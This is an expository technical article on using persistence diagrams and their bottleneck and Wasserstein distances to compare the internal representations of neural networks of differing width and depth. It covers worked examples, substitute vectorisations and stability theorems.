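# Persistence diagram distances as a similarity score for neural networks of different architectures

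## What would a similarity score for two neural networks have to do?

A persistence diagram is a list of number pairs that summarises the shape of a data set or weighted graph. Each pair gives the distances at which a cluster or loop appears and vanishes. The bottleneck distance and the Wasserstein distance are the two standard measures of how far apart two diagrams are. Researchers have used both to compare neural networks, by turning the inner workings of each network into a diagram and taking the distance between the diagrams as a score for how alike the networks are. The main attraction is that the networks can differ in width, depth and design. Whether the score is any good depends on what one wants from a similarity score.

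*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists practical uses for such scores: studying how training proceeds, what a model update changes and which networks to combine in an ensemble. Comparing outputs is easy but not enough, because two networks can reach the same answers through quite different internal states.

### Activations, layers and width

A neural network computes in stages, its layers. In the plainest design, layer $l$ takes the vector from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ to every entry:

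$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Each entry of the result is one neuron's output for the given input, called its activation. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Modern language models have more complicated layers, but each layer passes the next one a vector of fixed length for every token (a word or piece of a word), and people call that length the width of the model.

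*VASAE* (2026), a paper on interpreting such vectors, lists the sizes of two well-known language models. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If both models process the same sentence, a layer of GPT-2 produces 768 numbers for the last token and a layer of Llama produces 4,096. Subtraction works entry by entry, so 3,328 of Llama's numbers have no matching entry in GPT-2's vector. Padding the shorter vector with zeros would make subtraction possible, but the result would be meaningless because there is no reason for the fifth neuron of GPT-2 to correspond to the fifth neuron of Llama. The same problem arises when the widths are equal. Google's BERT base also has 768 neurons per layer, but there is no reason for its fifth neuron to correspond to GPT-2's. Even if two networks have the same design and training data,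 there is no reason for neurons in the same position to do the same job when the networks start from different random weights.

Wider models have more parameters within one family, but not reliably across families. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But among the 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), the one with the most parameters, GPT-OSS 120B, is also among the narrowest, at 2,880. A similarity score that drifts with width therefore does not drift reliably with model size.

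### What there is to compare

The most common object is a point cloud with one point per input. Running $N$ inputs through the network and recording the activations of one layer gives a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. Treating each row as a point and keeping only the distances between points produces an $N \times N$ table, whose size does not depend on the number of neurons in the layer. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), for example, records the last-token vectors of 250 prompts in five evenly spaced layers and follows the five resulting clouds of 250 points from one training checkpoint to the next.

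The neurons themselves can also be the vertices of a graph, with edges weighted in several ways. Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology*, use the trained weights, so their graph requires no input. Corneanu and colleagues, whose work Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) review in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, set the distance between two neurons to one minus the absolute correlation of their activations over a set of inputs. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies weight by activation, which gives a separate graph for each input. In all of these graphs, the number of vertices grows with the network, unlike the number of points in a point cloud of inputs.

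An attribution graph is more selective. It describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Single neurons in language models often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations in terms of "features", of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. The graph's vertices are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs and some error terms. The directed edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ times the effective weight between the two. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the vertices and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, which still leaves hundreds of vertices and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers often call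 the pruned graph a circuit.

### Cheap and comparable

Computing a similarity score involves summarizing each network and then comparing the summaries. A collection of 35 models contains 595 pairs, so a method that does most of its computation once per model has an advantage over one that starts afresh for every pair. Either step can require too much computation. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues obtained diagrams with about a million entries each, found the Wasserstein distance too computationally demanding at that size, and used simpler vector summaries instead. Ballester and colleagues report that large networks and data sets made the diagrams themselves infeasible to compute, so the researchers had to work with samples of neurons and inputs.

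Comparability is harder to get than it sounds. If two pairs of models both score 0.3, the number should stand for the same degree of similarity in both cases, even if one pair is wider or the experimenter used more inputs. Popular measures do not have this property. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, generated pairs of representations from independent random noise, so that there was no similarity to find, and scored them anyway. The scores came out well above zero and rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs. The reason is simple enough. Measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score between 0 and 1, in effect add up squared covariances between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Each covariance misses zero slightly by chance. For independent neurons with unit variance, widths $d_x$ and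 $d_y$ and $n$ inputs, the expected sum is

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA's normalisation removes only part of this and leaves a baseline of order $d/n$. With 1,024 inputs, $d/n$ is 0.75 for GPT-2 small and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Depth distorts scores in a similar way. Experimenters rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best score. GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B have 384 such pairs, while the two largest Llama 3 models, with 80 and 126 layers, have 10,080. The best of 10,080 chance scores will tend to be better than the best of 384.

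As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, recompute the score many times and move the zero point up to the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. An experimenter who reports the score of the best layer pair must also use the best layer pair from each shuffled run. Earlier work had found that language models resemble vision models more as they become more capable. After the correction, the correlation between capability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and a measure that only checks which inputs are nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

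In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) object to representation topology divergences, an existing family of topological scores, because their values have no upper limit, can grow with the number of inputs and depend on the scale of the distances. Users commonly divide all distances by a high quantile before computing the score, but Wang and Hu consider this a rule of thumb that cannot remove the effect of scale across very different settings.

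A good score should also ignore changes to a representation that don't matter. Researchers agree that the order of the neurons doesn't matter, because the numbering is arbitrary, but they disagree about other changes. Klabunde and colleagues sort the candidates into a hierarchy: rotating the whole cloud, shifting it, multiplying it by a constant, or applying any invertible linear map. Some researchers want a score to ignore all invertible linear maps, since the next layer could undo any of them. Others object that such a score discards too much information. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, which happens easily with widths in the thousands, the score treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

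### The specificity and sensitivity tests

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed two tests that have become a common starting point for deciding which changes matter.

The specificity test compares networks trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds behave much alike, so a layer in one should be close to the same layer in the other, and closer than it is to distant layers of its own network. Ding and colleagues tried this on five pairs of BERT base models. CKA did well, but an older measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), failed badly, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other model in the pair than from any other layer of its own network.

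The sensitivity test damages a representation on purpose. The experimenter deletes its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with the least important. Meanwhile a simple classifier tries to read the sentiment of a sentence from what is left. A useful measure should register the damage before the classifier has lost much accuracy. "Register" needs a yardstick, and Ding and colleagues take the distance between two networks that differ only in seed. On the last layer of BERT the order of merit reversed:

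| Measure | Components deleted before the measure registers it | Classifier accuracy by then (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The Procrustes distance rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap. It ranked in the middle here and had moderate specificity.

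Either test is easy to pass alone, since a score that is always zero is perfectly specific and one that jumps at every disturbance is perfectly sensitive. A more useful test is therefore a correlation. Given a set of representations, a reference $A$ and a measurable ability $f$, such as classifier accuracy, the test is whether the distance $d(A,B)$ ranks the other representations $B$ in the same order as the gap in ability $|f(A) - f(B)|$. This also allows for the fact that changing the seed can change a network's ability. Among 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed of their final training stage, accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from zero to nearly 60 per cent, and all three measures detected some of that variation. On a harder stress test involving arithmetic, none reached a rank correlation above 0.13.

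These tests mostly compare networks of the same architecture, so they provide little evidence about how well a score works across architectures. Ding and colleagues compared BERT base with BERT base and ResNet-14 with ResNet-14, and left comparisons between different architectures to future work. The later benchmark *ReSi* (2024) is much broader, with 14 architectures, seven data sets and ten seeds of each, and it also checks scores against differences in behaviour. But a typical setting has 45 model pairs, the number of pairs among ten models, so the benchmark mostly repeats the same-architecture comparison for more architectures and data sets. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests its own measures on *ReSi*, warns that performance depends heavily on the task.

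*Measuring the Measures* (2025) does compare networks of different architectures. It takes 35 vision models from four design families and scores similarity measures by how well they tell the families apart. This is a reasonable test, but it conflicts with the goal of Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, who want networks trained for the same task to come out as similar whatever their architecture. No score can fully meet both goals, so anyone who uses a diagram distance across architectures has to decide beforehand whether a difference in design should count towards the distance or be ignored.

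### From four points to a persistence diagram

The construction starts with a simplicial complex, which is a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues, all called "simplices". A complex that contains a simplex must also contain all its faces. For example, a complex that contains a triangle also contains its three edges, and one that contains an edge also contains its two endpoints. An ordinary graph is a complex with only points and edges.

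Homology uses algebra to count the holes in a complex. The homology group $H_0$ counts connected components, and $H_1$ counts independent loops that are not filled in by triangles in the complex. A set of edges is a cycle if every vertex touches an even number of them. Two cycles count as the same loop if adding outlines of triangles in the complex turns one into the other, where an edge that occurs twice cancels out. The outline of a single triangle in the complex is therefore a cycle but does not count as a hole.

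A cloud of points has no edges or triangles, so we have to add them. The Vietoris–Rips complex at threshold $t$ contains every set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most $t$. Usually no single threshold is the right one, so persistent homology uses them all. As $t$ rises from zero, the complex can only grow, and the sequence of complexes is called a filtration. Each component and each loop has a birth, the threshold at which it first appears, and a death, the threshold at which the component merges with another or the loop fills in. The persistence diagram is the collection of all these (birth, death) pairs, also called bars, including repeats.

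The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 have six distances between them, four of 1 along the sides and two of √2 (about 1.41) along the diagonals.

| Threshold | What enters | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the four points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 | both diagonals, four triangles, one tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

At threshold 0 each corner of the square is a separate component. At 1 all four sides enter. Three of them are enough to join the corners into one component, so three components die and one remains at every later threshold. The fourth side closes a loop. At √2 the diagonals enter. Any three corners are now within √2 of each other, so the triangles enter too. Two triangles that share a diagonal cover the square. The diagonal cancels when their outlines are added, leaving the loop around the edge, so that loop dies. The diagram for $H_0$ is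 (0, 1) three times and (0, ∞) once. The diagram for $H_1$ is the single pair (1, √2).

Some papers, such as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), describe the same process with balls growing around the points. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so recording radii instead of distances halves every number.

The calculation used only the six distances between the corners, not their coordinates, so the same square in a space of 768 or 4,096 dimensions has the same diagram. Renumbering the neurons does not change the diagram, nor does rotating or shifting the cloud. A point cloud of 250 inputs always has 250 bars in $H_0$, 249 of which end, whatever the width of the layer. The baseline available to Pérez-Fernández and colleagues, subtracting one weight matrix from another, works only when the matrices have similar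 sizes. Their experiments varied the width from 128 to 1,024 and the number of layers from 2 to 10, and all of those networks have diagrams. Width may also add little to the shape of a cloud. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* cites measurements on OPT, a family of language models, in which the intrinsic dimension of the representations (roughly, the number of independent directions the cloud occupies locally) stayed around 10 while the width rose from 1,024 to 4,096.

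But two persistence diagrams can have the same form without their points meaning the same thing. In a neuron graph the vertices are neurons, so if all of them enter at the start, a layer of 768 neurons contributes 768 bars to $H_0$ and a layer of 4,096 contributes 4,096. In a point cloud of activations, the number of $H_0$ bars doesn't depend on the layer's width, but the bars' endpoints scale with the activations. Doubling all activations moves the loop of the square from (1, √2) to (2, 2√2).

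The diagram of a point cloud also doesn't show which input produced which point. This is convenient when two models have seen different inputs, but it makes the correction that Gröger and colleagues devised unusable. Shuffling the rows of a table doesn't change its diagram, so every shuffled score equals the original one. Users of diagram distances need another way to find out what score two unrelated networks would get.

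## How is the distance between two persistence diagrams computed?

Each bar of a persistence diagram is a point in the plane, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical axis. To compare two diagrams, one pairs off their points, measures how far each point has to move to reach its partner, and combines these lengths into a single number. The distance between the diagrams is the smallest such number over all possible pairings. The bottleneck and Wasserstein distances differ only in how they combine the lengths.

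### Matchings and the diagonal

The move from $(b,d)$ to $(b',d')$ has length $\max(|b-b'|,\,|d-d'|)$, the larger of the change in birth and the change in death. Two diagrams often have different numbers of points, so some points have no partner. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 have one loop, the pair (1, √2). A fifth point in the centre would be about 0.71 from each corner, so it would already be connected to all four when the sides enter at threshold 1. Four triangles would enter together with the sides and fill the square. The five points therefore have no loops, and (1, √2) has no partner.

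The definition solves this by letting unmatched points move to the diagonal, the line where birth equals death. A point on the diagonal would be a feature that dies the moment it appears, so the definition can add as many such points as needed without changing the diagram. The nearest diagonal point to $(b,d)$ has both coordinates equal to the bar's midpoint, $(b+d)/2$, and is $(d-b)/2$ away, which is half the bar's length. For the loop of the square, this distance is (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.21.

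The diagonal also matters when both diagrams have the same number of bars. Matching the bar (1, 1.2) with the bar (9, 9.2) would give a distance of 8, while leaving both unmatched gives a distance of only 0.1 from each to the diagonal.

For finite diagrams $A$ and $B$, let $\gamma$ be a matching between some points of $A$ and some points of $B$, let $U$ be the points left over from both, and let $\ell(u)$ be the length of a leftover bar. In the form used by Uribe Castañeda and Petrache (2026), in *Projected and Reflected Sliced Wasserstein Kernels for Persistence Diagrams*, the bottleneck distance is

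$$d_B(A,B) = \min_{\gamma}\, \max\left\{ \max_{(x,y)\in\gamma} \|x-y\|_\infty,\ \max_{u\in U} \frac{\ell(u)}{2} \right\}$$

and the $p$-Wasserstein distance, for any $p \geq 1$, is

$$W_p(A,B) = \min_{\gamma} \left( \sum_{(x,y)\in\gamma} \|x-y\|_\infty^p + \sum_{u\in U} \left(\frac{\ell(u)}{2}\right)^p \right)^{1/p}$$

where $\|x-y\|_\infty$ is the length of the move as defined above. The bottleneck distance keeps only the largest move, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up all of them.

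$H_0$ and $H_1$ have separate diagrams, so comparing two networks gives one distance for components and another for loops. A single score has to combine the two. Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, add the $p$-th powers of the separate distances and take the $p$-th root.

### Infinite bars

An infinite bar is infinitely far from any finite bar and from the diagonal. The usual convention, as stated in *A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026), is to match infinite bars only with each other and to count ∞ − ∞ as 0. If one diagram has more infinite bars than the other, the distance between the diagrams is infinite.

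Infinite bars are harmless for point clouds, because each cloud has just one, born at 0, and the distance between the two is zero. Neuron graphs can have more, because some graphs never become connected and some loops never fill in. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues replaced every infinite death with 1.0, the top of their normalised range of weights. This keeps the distance finite, but an unmatched bar from 0 to 1.0 then contributes a distance of 0.5, so the cap itself can determine the bottleneck distance. *Statistical topological data analysis using persistence landscapes* (Bubenik, 2012) cuts the infinite bar off at the largest value in the data in one example, and in another uses reduced homology, which leaves one component out of the count.

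### An example by hand

For example, two clouds of four points each might have components that die at 1, 2 and 4 in the first and at 1, 3 and 5 in the second. All births are 0, and the two infinite bars match at distance 0. The optimal matching pairs the finite bars in order of length, so their endpoints move by 0, 1 and 1. The bottleneck distance is the largest move, 1. $W_1$ is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and $W_2$ is √(0 + 1 + 1) = √2, about 1.41.

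If we now add 1,000 bars of length 0.1 to the first diagram, the best matching leaves them all unmatched, and each counts as a distance of 0.05. The bottleneck distance is still 1, because 0.05 is less than 1. $W_1$ rises by 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, to 52. For $W_2$, the new bars add 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 under the root, which gives √4.5, or about 2.12.

| $p$ | $W_p$ for the original pair | $W_p$ with 1,000 short bars added |
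|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ∞ (bottleneck) | 1 | 1 |

The numbers fall from top to bottom in both columns, and this holds for any pair of diagrams: $W_p$ never increases as $p$ grows, and its limit is the bottleneck distance. Raising moves to a high power makes the largest one dominate the sum. Uribe Castañeda and Petrache give the bounds

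$$d_B(A,B) \;\le\; W_p(A,B) \;\le\; (|A|+|B|)^{1/p}\, d_B(A,B)$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of finite bars. The enlarged pair has 1,006 bars between them, so $W_1$ could in principle have been 1,006 times the bottleneck distance, but $W_{10}$ could not have been more than about twice it.

The bottleneck distance depends only on the feature that has to move farthest. If the second cloud's components had died at 1, 2 and 5, two of the three bars would have matched exactly instead of one, but the distance would still have been 1. Świder (2024), in *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, used the bottleneck distance on activations from convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and points out that changes in the data affect it only if they alter the largest move. He also warns that it is not robust to extra data points. For example,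 adding one input at the centre of the square removed the only loop.

*An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) presents the Wasserstein distance as a way around the drawbacks of taking a maximum, but this distance adds up noise as well as signal. For neural networks, the number of inputs determines the number of $H_0$ bars in a point cloud. Running the first model on 1,000 more inputs, each landing very close to an old one, would produce a diagram much like the enlarged one here, even though the model had not changed. Together, $k$ identical unmatched bars contribute $k^{1/p}$ times as much to the distance as one of them would alone. For 1,000 bars, that factor is 1,000 for $W_1$, about 32 for $W_2$ and 10 for $W_3$. Świder advises comparing representations only when they have the same number of elements.

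Dividing by the number of bars does not solve the problem. In the example, adding the short bars lowers $W_1$ per bar from 2/6 = 0.33 to 52/1,006 = 0.05, so the noise would make the two clouds look more alike.

Published values of $W_1$ may also differ because researchers measure the moves differently. When $p = 1$, Skraba and Turner add the change in birth to the change in death instead of taking the larger one. An unmatched bar then adds its full length to the distance, so the 1,000 short bars add 100 instead of 50. For a fixed $p$, the two conventions agree up to a constant factor, which is enough for most theorems but not for comparing a score of 52 from one paper with 102 from another.

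### Substitutes for the Wasserstein distance

One can instead compare summaries of the diagrams, which is faster. Many standard statistical methods also do not work with diagrams directly, because they need vectors that can be added and averaged. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues used landscapes, silhouettes and heat vectorisations, computed after dropping all bars shorter than 0.01. Dropping these bars moves a diagram by less than 0.005 in bottleneck distance, but dropping 100,000 of them could move it by nearly 500 in $W_1$.

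The sliced Wasserstein distance is the substitute closest to the original. *Sliced Wasserstein Kernel for Persistence Diagrams* (Carrière, Cuturi and Oudot, 2017) adapted it to persistence diagrams. The method first adds the diagonal projections of each diagram's points to the other diagram, so that both have the same number of points. It then projects all points onto a line through the origin, where sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives the best matching. The sliced distance is the total distance between paired points, averaged over all directions of the line. In the worked example, the total is 2 on the death axis and 1 on the birth axis. Carrière and colleagues used only six directions for diagrams with thousands of points.

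How faithful is it to $W_1$? Uribe Castañeda and Petrache proved that it is at most $4\sqrt{2}/\pi$, or about 1.8, times $W_1$. The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. For diagrams with at most $N$ points, the sliced distance is at least

$$\frac{2}{\pi\,\bigl(1 + 2N(2N-1)\bigr)}\; W_1$$

which for the 249 finite $H_0$ bars of a cloud of 250 inputs is less than three millionths of $W_1$. This is a worst case and ordinary diagrams may do far better, but a small sliced distance does not prove that $W_1$ is small. Uribe Castañeda and Petrache also found that the sliced versions for $p > 1$ violate the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two diagrams can exceed the total distance by way of a third.

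Bubenik's persistence landscapes turn each diagram into a sequence of functions $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, so two diagrams can be compared without matching their points. Each bar gets a tent that rises from zero at the birth to half the bar's length at the midpoint and falls back to zero at the death. The value $\lambda_k(t)$ is the height of the $k$-th tallest tent at threshold $t$. One distance between two landscapes is the area between their $k$-th functions, summed over all $k$.

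Because a tent's area is a quarter of the square of its bar's length, long bars count for much more than they do in $W_1$. In the example, the area between the original landscapes is 3.5. The move from 4 to 5 contributes 2.25 and the move from 2 to 3 contributes 1.25, whereas each adds 1 to $W_1$. The 1,000 short bars increase the area by only 2.5, to 6, but increase $W_1$ from 2 to 52. A drawback is that the area is in squared units, so doubling all activations quadruples it but only doubles the bottleneck and Wasserstein distances of a point cloud. The largest vertical gap between the landscapes, which can be used instead of the area, never exceeds the bottleneck distance and equals it in the example.

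A silhouette is a weighted average of the same tents. Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic Convergence of Persistence Landscapes and Silhouettes*, weight each tent by a power of its bar's length and divide by the total weight, so duplicating every bar leaves the silhouette unchanged. A higher power reduces the influence of noise. With a power of 1, the three original bars have a total weight of 7 and the 1,000 short ones have 100, so the original bars account for less than 7 per cent of the weight. They account for 68 per cent with a power of 2 and almost 99 per cent with a power of 3. With a high power, however, the silhouette describes little besides the longest bars.

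In *Persistence Images* (2015), Adams, Chepushtanova and colleagues introduced persistence images, which turn a diagram into a grid of pixels. The method shears the diagram so that the diagonal lies flat, puts a small Gaussian bump on every point, adds the bumps up and records the result on the grid. The user has to choose the width of the bumps and the resolution of the grid (*Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity*, 2026), and also how to weight the points. According to *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (2025), weighting each point by its bar's length is common. This would again give the 1,000 short bars 93 per cent of the total. Both models need the same grid, so if one has much larger activations, most of its points may fall outside a grid drawn for the other.

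Heat vectorisations also blur the diagram, but treat the diagonal differently. Each point is a source of heat, its mirror image across the diagonal is an equally strong source of cold, and both spread for a fixed time. The point for a short bar lies close to its mirror image, so the two nearly cancel. The user must choose the diffusion time. Carrière and colleagues knew of no clear rule for choosing it and tried 13 values between 0.001 and 1,000. In their tests, the best substitute depended on the data. A heat-based score classified 64 per cent of simulated orbits correctly, against 84 per cent for a score based on the sliced distance, but it did better on image textures, with 99 per cent against 96.

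### From distance to similarity

Identical diagrams have distance 0, but neither the bottleneck nor the Wasserstein distance has an upper limit. To get a similarity score between 0 and 1, like CKA's, one also has to choose how to convert the distance.

One option is to divide the distance by the value obtained when every bar is left unmatched, which is an upper bound on the distance. For the bottleneck distance, this bound is half the longest bar in either diagram. In the example it is 2.5, so the similarity is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, with or without the short bars. For $W_1$, the bound is half the total length of all bars, and the similarity drops from 0.75 to 0.10 when the short bars are added. The bound also differs from pair to pair. A single outlying input with a very long bar raises it, and can make two models look more alike if both have such an outlier in about the same place.

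Carrière and colleagues instead pass the sliced distance through an exponential,

$$k(A,B) = \exp\left(-\frac{SW(A,B)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical diagrams and approaches 0 as they move apart. Everything depends on $\sigma$. At a distance of 2, the score is 0.14 if $2\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.82 if $2\sigma^2 = 10$. Carrière and colleagues chose $\sigma$ by cross-validation, from candidates based on the distances in the training data, such as the square root of the median distance. That works well for training a classifier. As a similarity score for networks it would be circular, because with $\sigma$ equal to that square root, a pair at the median distance always scores $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61, whether the networks in the collection are nearly identical or have nothing in common.

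## What do the stability theorems guarantee?

Researchers who compare networks by their persistence diagrams often rely on stability theorems, which put an upper limit on the distance between two diagrams in terms of how much the underlying data differ. A similarity score needs such a limit because the distance would mean little if tiny errors in the activations could change a diagram completely. But each theorem has conditions that pairs of neural networks do not always meet.

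### Two filtrations of one complex

The oldest theorem compares two functions on the same space. The points where a function $f$ is at most $t$ form a set that grows as $t$ rises, which gives a filtration and therefore a diagram $D(f)$. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved that

$$d_B\bigl(D(f), D(g)\bigr) \le \|f-g\|_\infty$$

where the right-hand side is the largest difference between $f$ and $g$ anywhere in the space. The space must have the same shape as some finite simplicial complex. The functions must be continuous and "tame", which means that the homology changes at only finitely many thresholds and the homology groups always have finite dimension.

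For neural networks, the finite version of the theorem is enough. It compares two functions, $f$ and $g$, that each give every simplex of the same finite complex a threshold at which it enters. The only condition is that no simplex enters before its faces. *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (Skraba and Turner, 2021) gives a short proof for this case. The proof moves every threshold at constant speed from its value under $f$ to its value under $g$. As long as the simplices enter in the same order, the same simplices create and destroy the same components and loops. Each point of the diagram takes its birth from the threshold of one simplex and its death from the threshold of another, so it cannot move further than the thresholds do. The order changes only when two thresholds cross, which happens at most $n(n-1)/2$ times for $n$ simplices. The diagram does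 not jump at a crossing, because either order gives the same diagram when two simplices enter together. Adding up the movements between crossings gives the bound.

For example, suppose three vertices A, B and C all enter at 0, and edges AB, BC and AC enter at 1, 2 and 3. One component dies at 1 and another at 2. Suppose BC's value then rises to 3 while AC's falls to 2 at the same rate. At first BC still connects C to the rest, so the second death rises with it. After the two values meet at 2.5, AC enters before BC and connects C instead, so the death falls back to 2. The theorem bounds the distance between the first and last diagrams by 1, but the actual distance is 0.

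The theorem also implies that a bar of length $\ell$, which lies $\ell/2$ from the diagonal, cannot vanish unless some threshold changes by at least $\ell/2$. The loop of the unit square has length 0.41, so a loop remains if all six distances change by up to 0.2. Cohen-Steiner and colleagues suggest measuring a feature's importance by the change needed to eliminate it. *Persistent Homology and Equivariance in Data Analysis* (2026) includes a more local result: if the change $\eta$ is small enough, a point that occurs $m$ times in one diagram has exactly $m$ points of the other within $\eta$ of it.

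The number of components or loops at a single threshold is not stable in this way. *Capturing Dynamics of Time-Varying Data via Topology* (Xian, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compares four points that are all at distance 1 from each other with four points that are all at distance $1+\varepsilon$. The bottleneck distance between their persistence diagrams is at most $\varepsilon$, but at threshold $1+\varepsilon/2$ the first set has one component and the second has four. With a million points in each set, the counts would be one and a million.

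### Two models with the same inputs

A Vietoris–Rips filtration also comes from a function on a complex. A set of points enters at the largest distance between any two of its members. If two models process the same $n$ inputs, the vertices of both filtrations are the inputs, and both functions live on the complex that contains every subset of them. Write $d_X(i,j)$ and $d_Y(i,j)$ for the distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ in a layer of each model. If no distance changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then neither does the largest distance in any set, so

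$$d_B(D_X, D_Y) \le \max_{i,j}\, \bigl|d_X(i,j) - d_Y(i,j)\bigr|$$

Neither layer width nor model depth appears in this bound. With 250 sentences, a layer of GPT-2 small and a layer of Llama-3.1-8B each give 31,125 pairwise distances. If every distance in one layer is within 0.1 of its counterpart in the other, the bottleneck distance is at most 0.1 for both components and loops.

The bound also implies that layers with a small Procrustes distance have similar diagrams. Padding the narrower layer with zeros and rotating it to fit the other layer as closely as possible leaves the distances between its inputs unchanged. The Procrustes distance $P$ is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps that remain between matching inputs. The distance between two inputs can then differ by at most $\sqrt{2}\,P$ from one layer to the other, so the bottleneck distance between the diagrams is at most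 $\sqrt{2}\,P$.

### Different inputs and the Gromov–Hausdorff distance

If the models processed different inputs, or different numbers of them, the two filtrations have no common set of vertices. The theorem for this case uses the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which compares two sets that do not lie in a common space.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets in the same space is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the nearest point of the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance that can be reached or approached by placing both sets in a common space without changing the distances within either.

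Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2013), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, use an equivalent definition that is easier to work with. A correspondence $C$ between $X$ and $Y$ is a list of pairs $(x,y)$ in which every point of both sets occurs at least once. One point may have several partners, so the sets can differ in size. The distortion of a correspondence is the largest difference between the distance separating two points of $X$ and the distance separating their partners in $Y$. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half the smallest possible distortion:

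$$d_{GH}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{2}\,\inf_C\ \sup_{(x,y),\,(x',y')\in C} \bigl|d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')\bigr|$$

The theorem for Vietoris–Rips filtrations is

$$d_B(D_X, D_Y) \le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y)$$

It holds whenever $X$ and $Y$ are totally bounded, which means that for any $r > 0$, every point in the set lies within $r$ of one of finitely many points. All finite clouds and all bounded sets of activation vectors meet this condition.

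The factors 2 and ½ cancel, so the right-hand side is the smallest distortion. When two models have the same inputs, one correspondence pairs each input with itself, which gives the earlier bound. For diagrams that record ball radii instead of distances, the factor 2 disappears.

The proof uses a correspondence with distortion at most $\varepsilon$ to map features between the two clouds. If a set of points in $X$ has entered by threshold $t$, its partners in $Y$ are at most $t+\varepsilon$ apart, so they have entered by $t+\varepsilon$. The same holds from $Y$ to $X$. A loop in $X$ at threshold $t$ can therefore be mapped to $Y$ at $t+\varepsilon$ and back to $X$ at $t+2\varepsilon$, where it counts as the same loop as the original. If the loop lasts longer than $2\varepsilon$ in $X$ and is mapped soon after its birth, it is still open when it returns. It must then have been open in $Y` as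 well, because a filled-in loop would have returned filled in. Such a pair of maps is called an interleaving, and a general algebraic theorem turns it into a matching of the diagrams that moves no point by more than $\varepsilon$.

The factor 2 cannot be reduced. In the example from Xian and colleagues, with distances of 1 and $1+\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is $\varepsilon/2$ and the bottleneck distance is $\varepsilon$.

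The theorem also limits how much extra inputs can change the diagrams. If every new point lies within $r$ of an old one, pairing it with that old point gives a distortion of at most $2r$, or $r$ if there is only one new point. A thousand near-copies of old inputs therefore hardly affect the bottleneck distance, though they can change $W_1$ much more. An input far from all the others can have a larger effect. If we add the centre of the unit square to its four corners, the new point is 0.71 from each corner, so the bottleneck distance between the old and new diagrams is at most 0.71. The actual distances are 0.35 for components and 0.21 for loops.

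If a sample of inputs comes within $r$ of every activation vector that a layer can produce, the sample's diagram is within $2r$ of the diagram for the full set. Two models can therefore be compared using different samples if both samples are dense enough, which is hard to achieve in a space with many dimensions.

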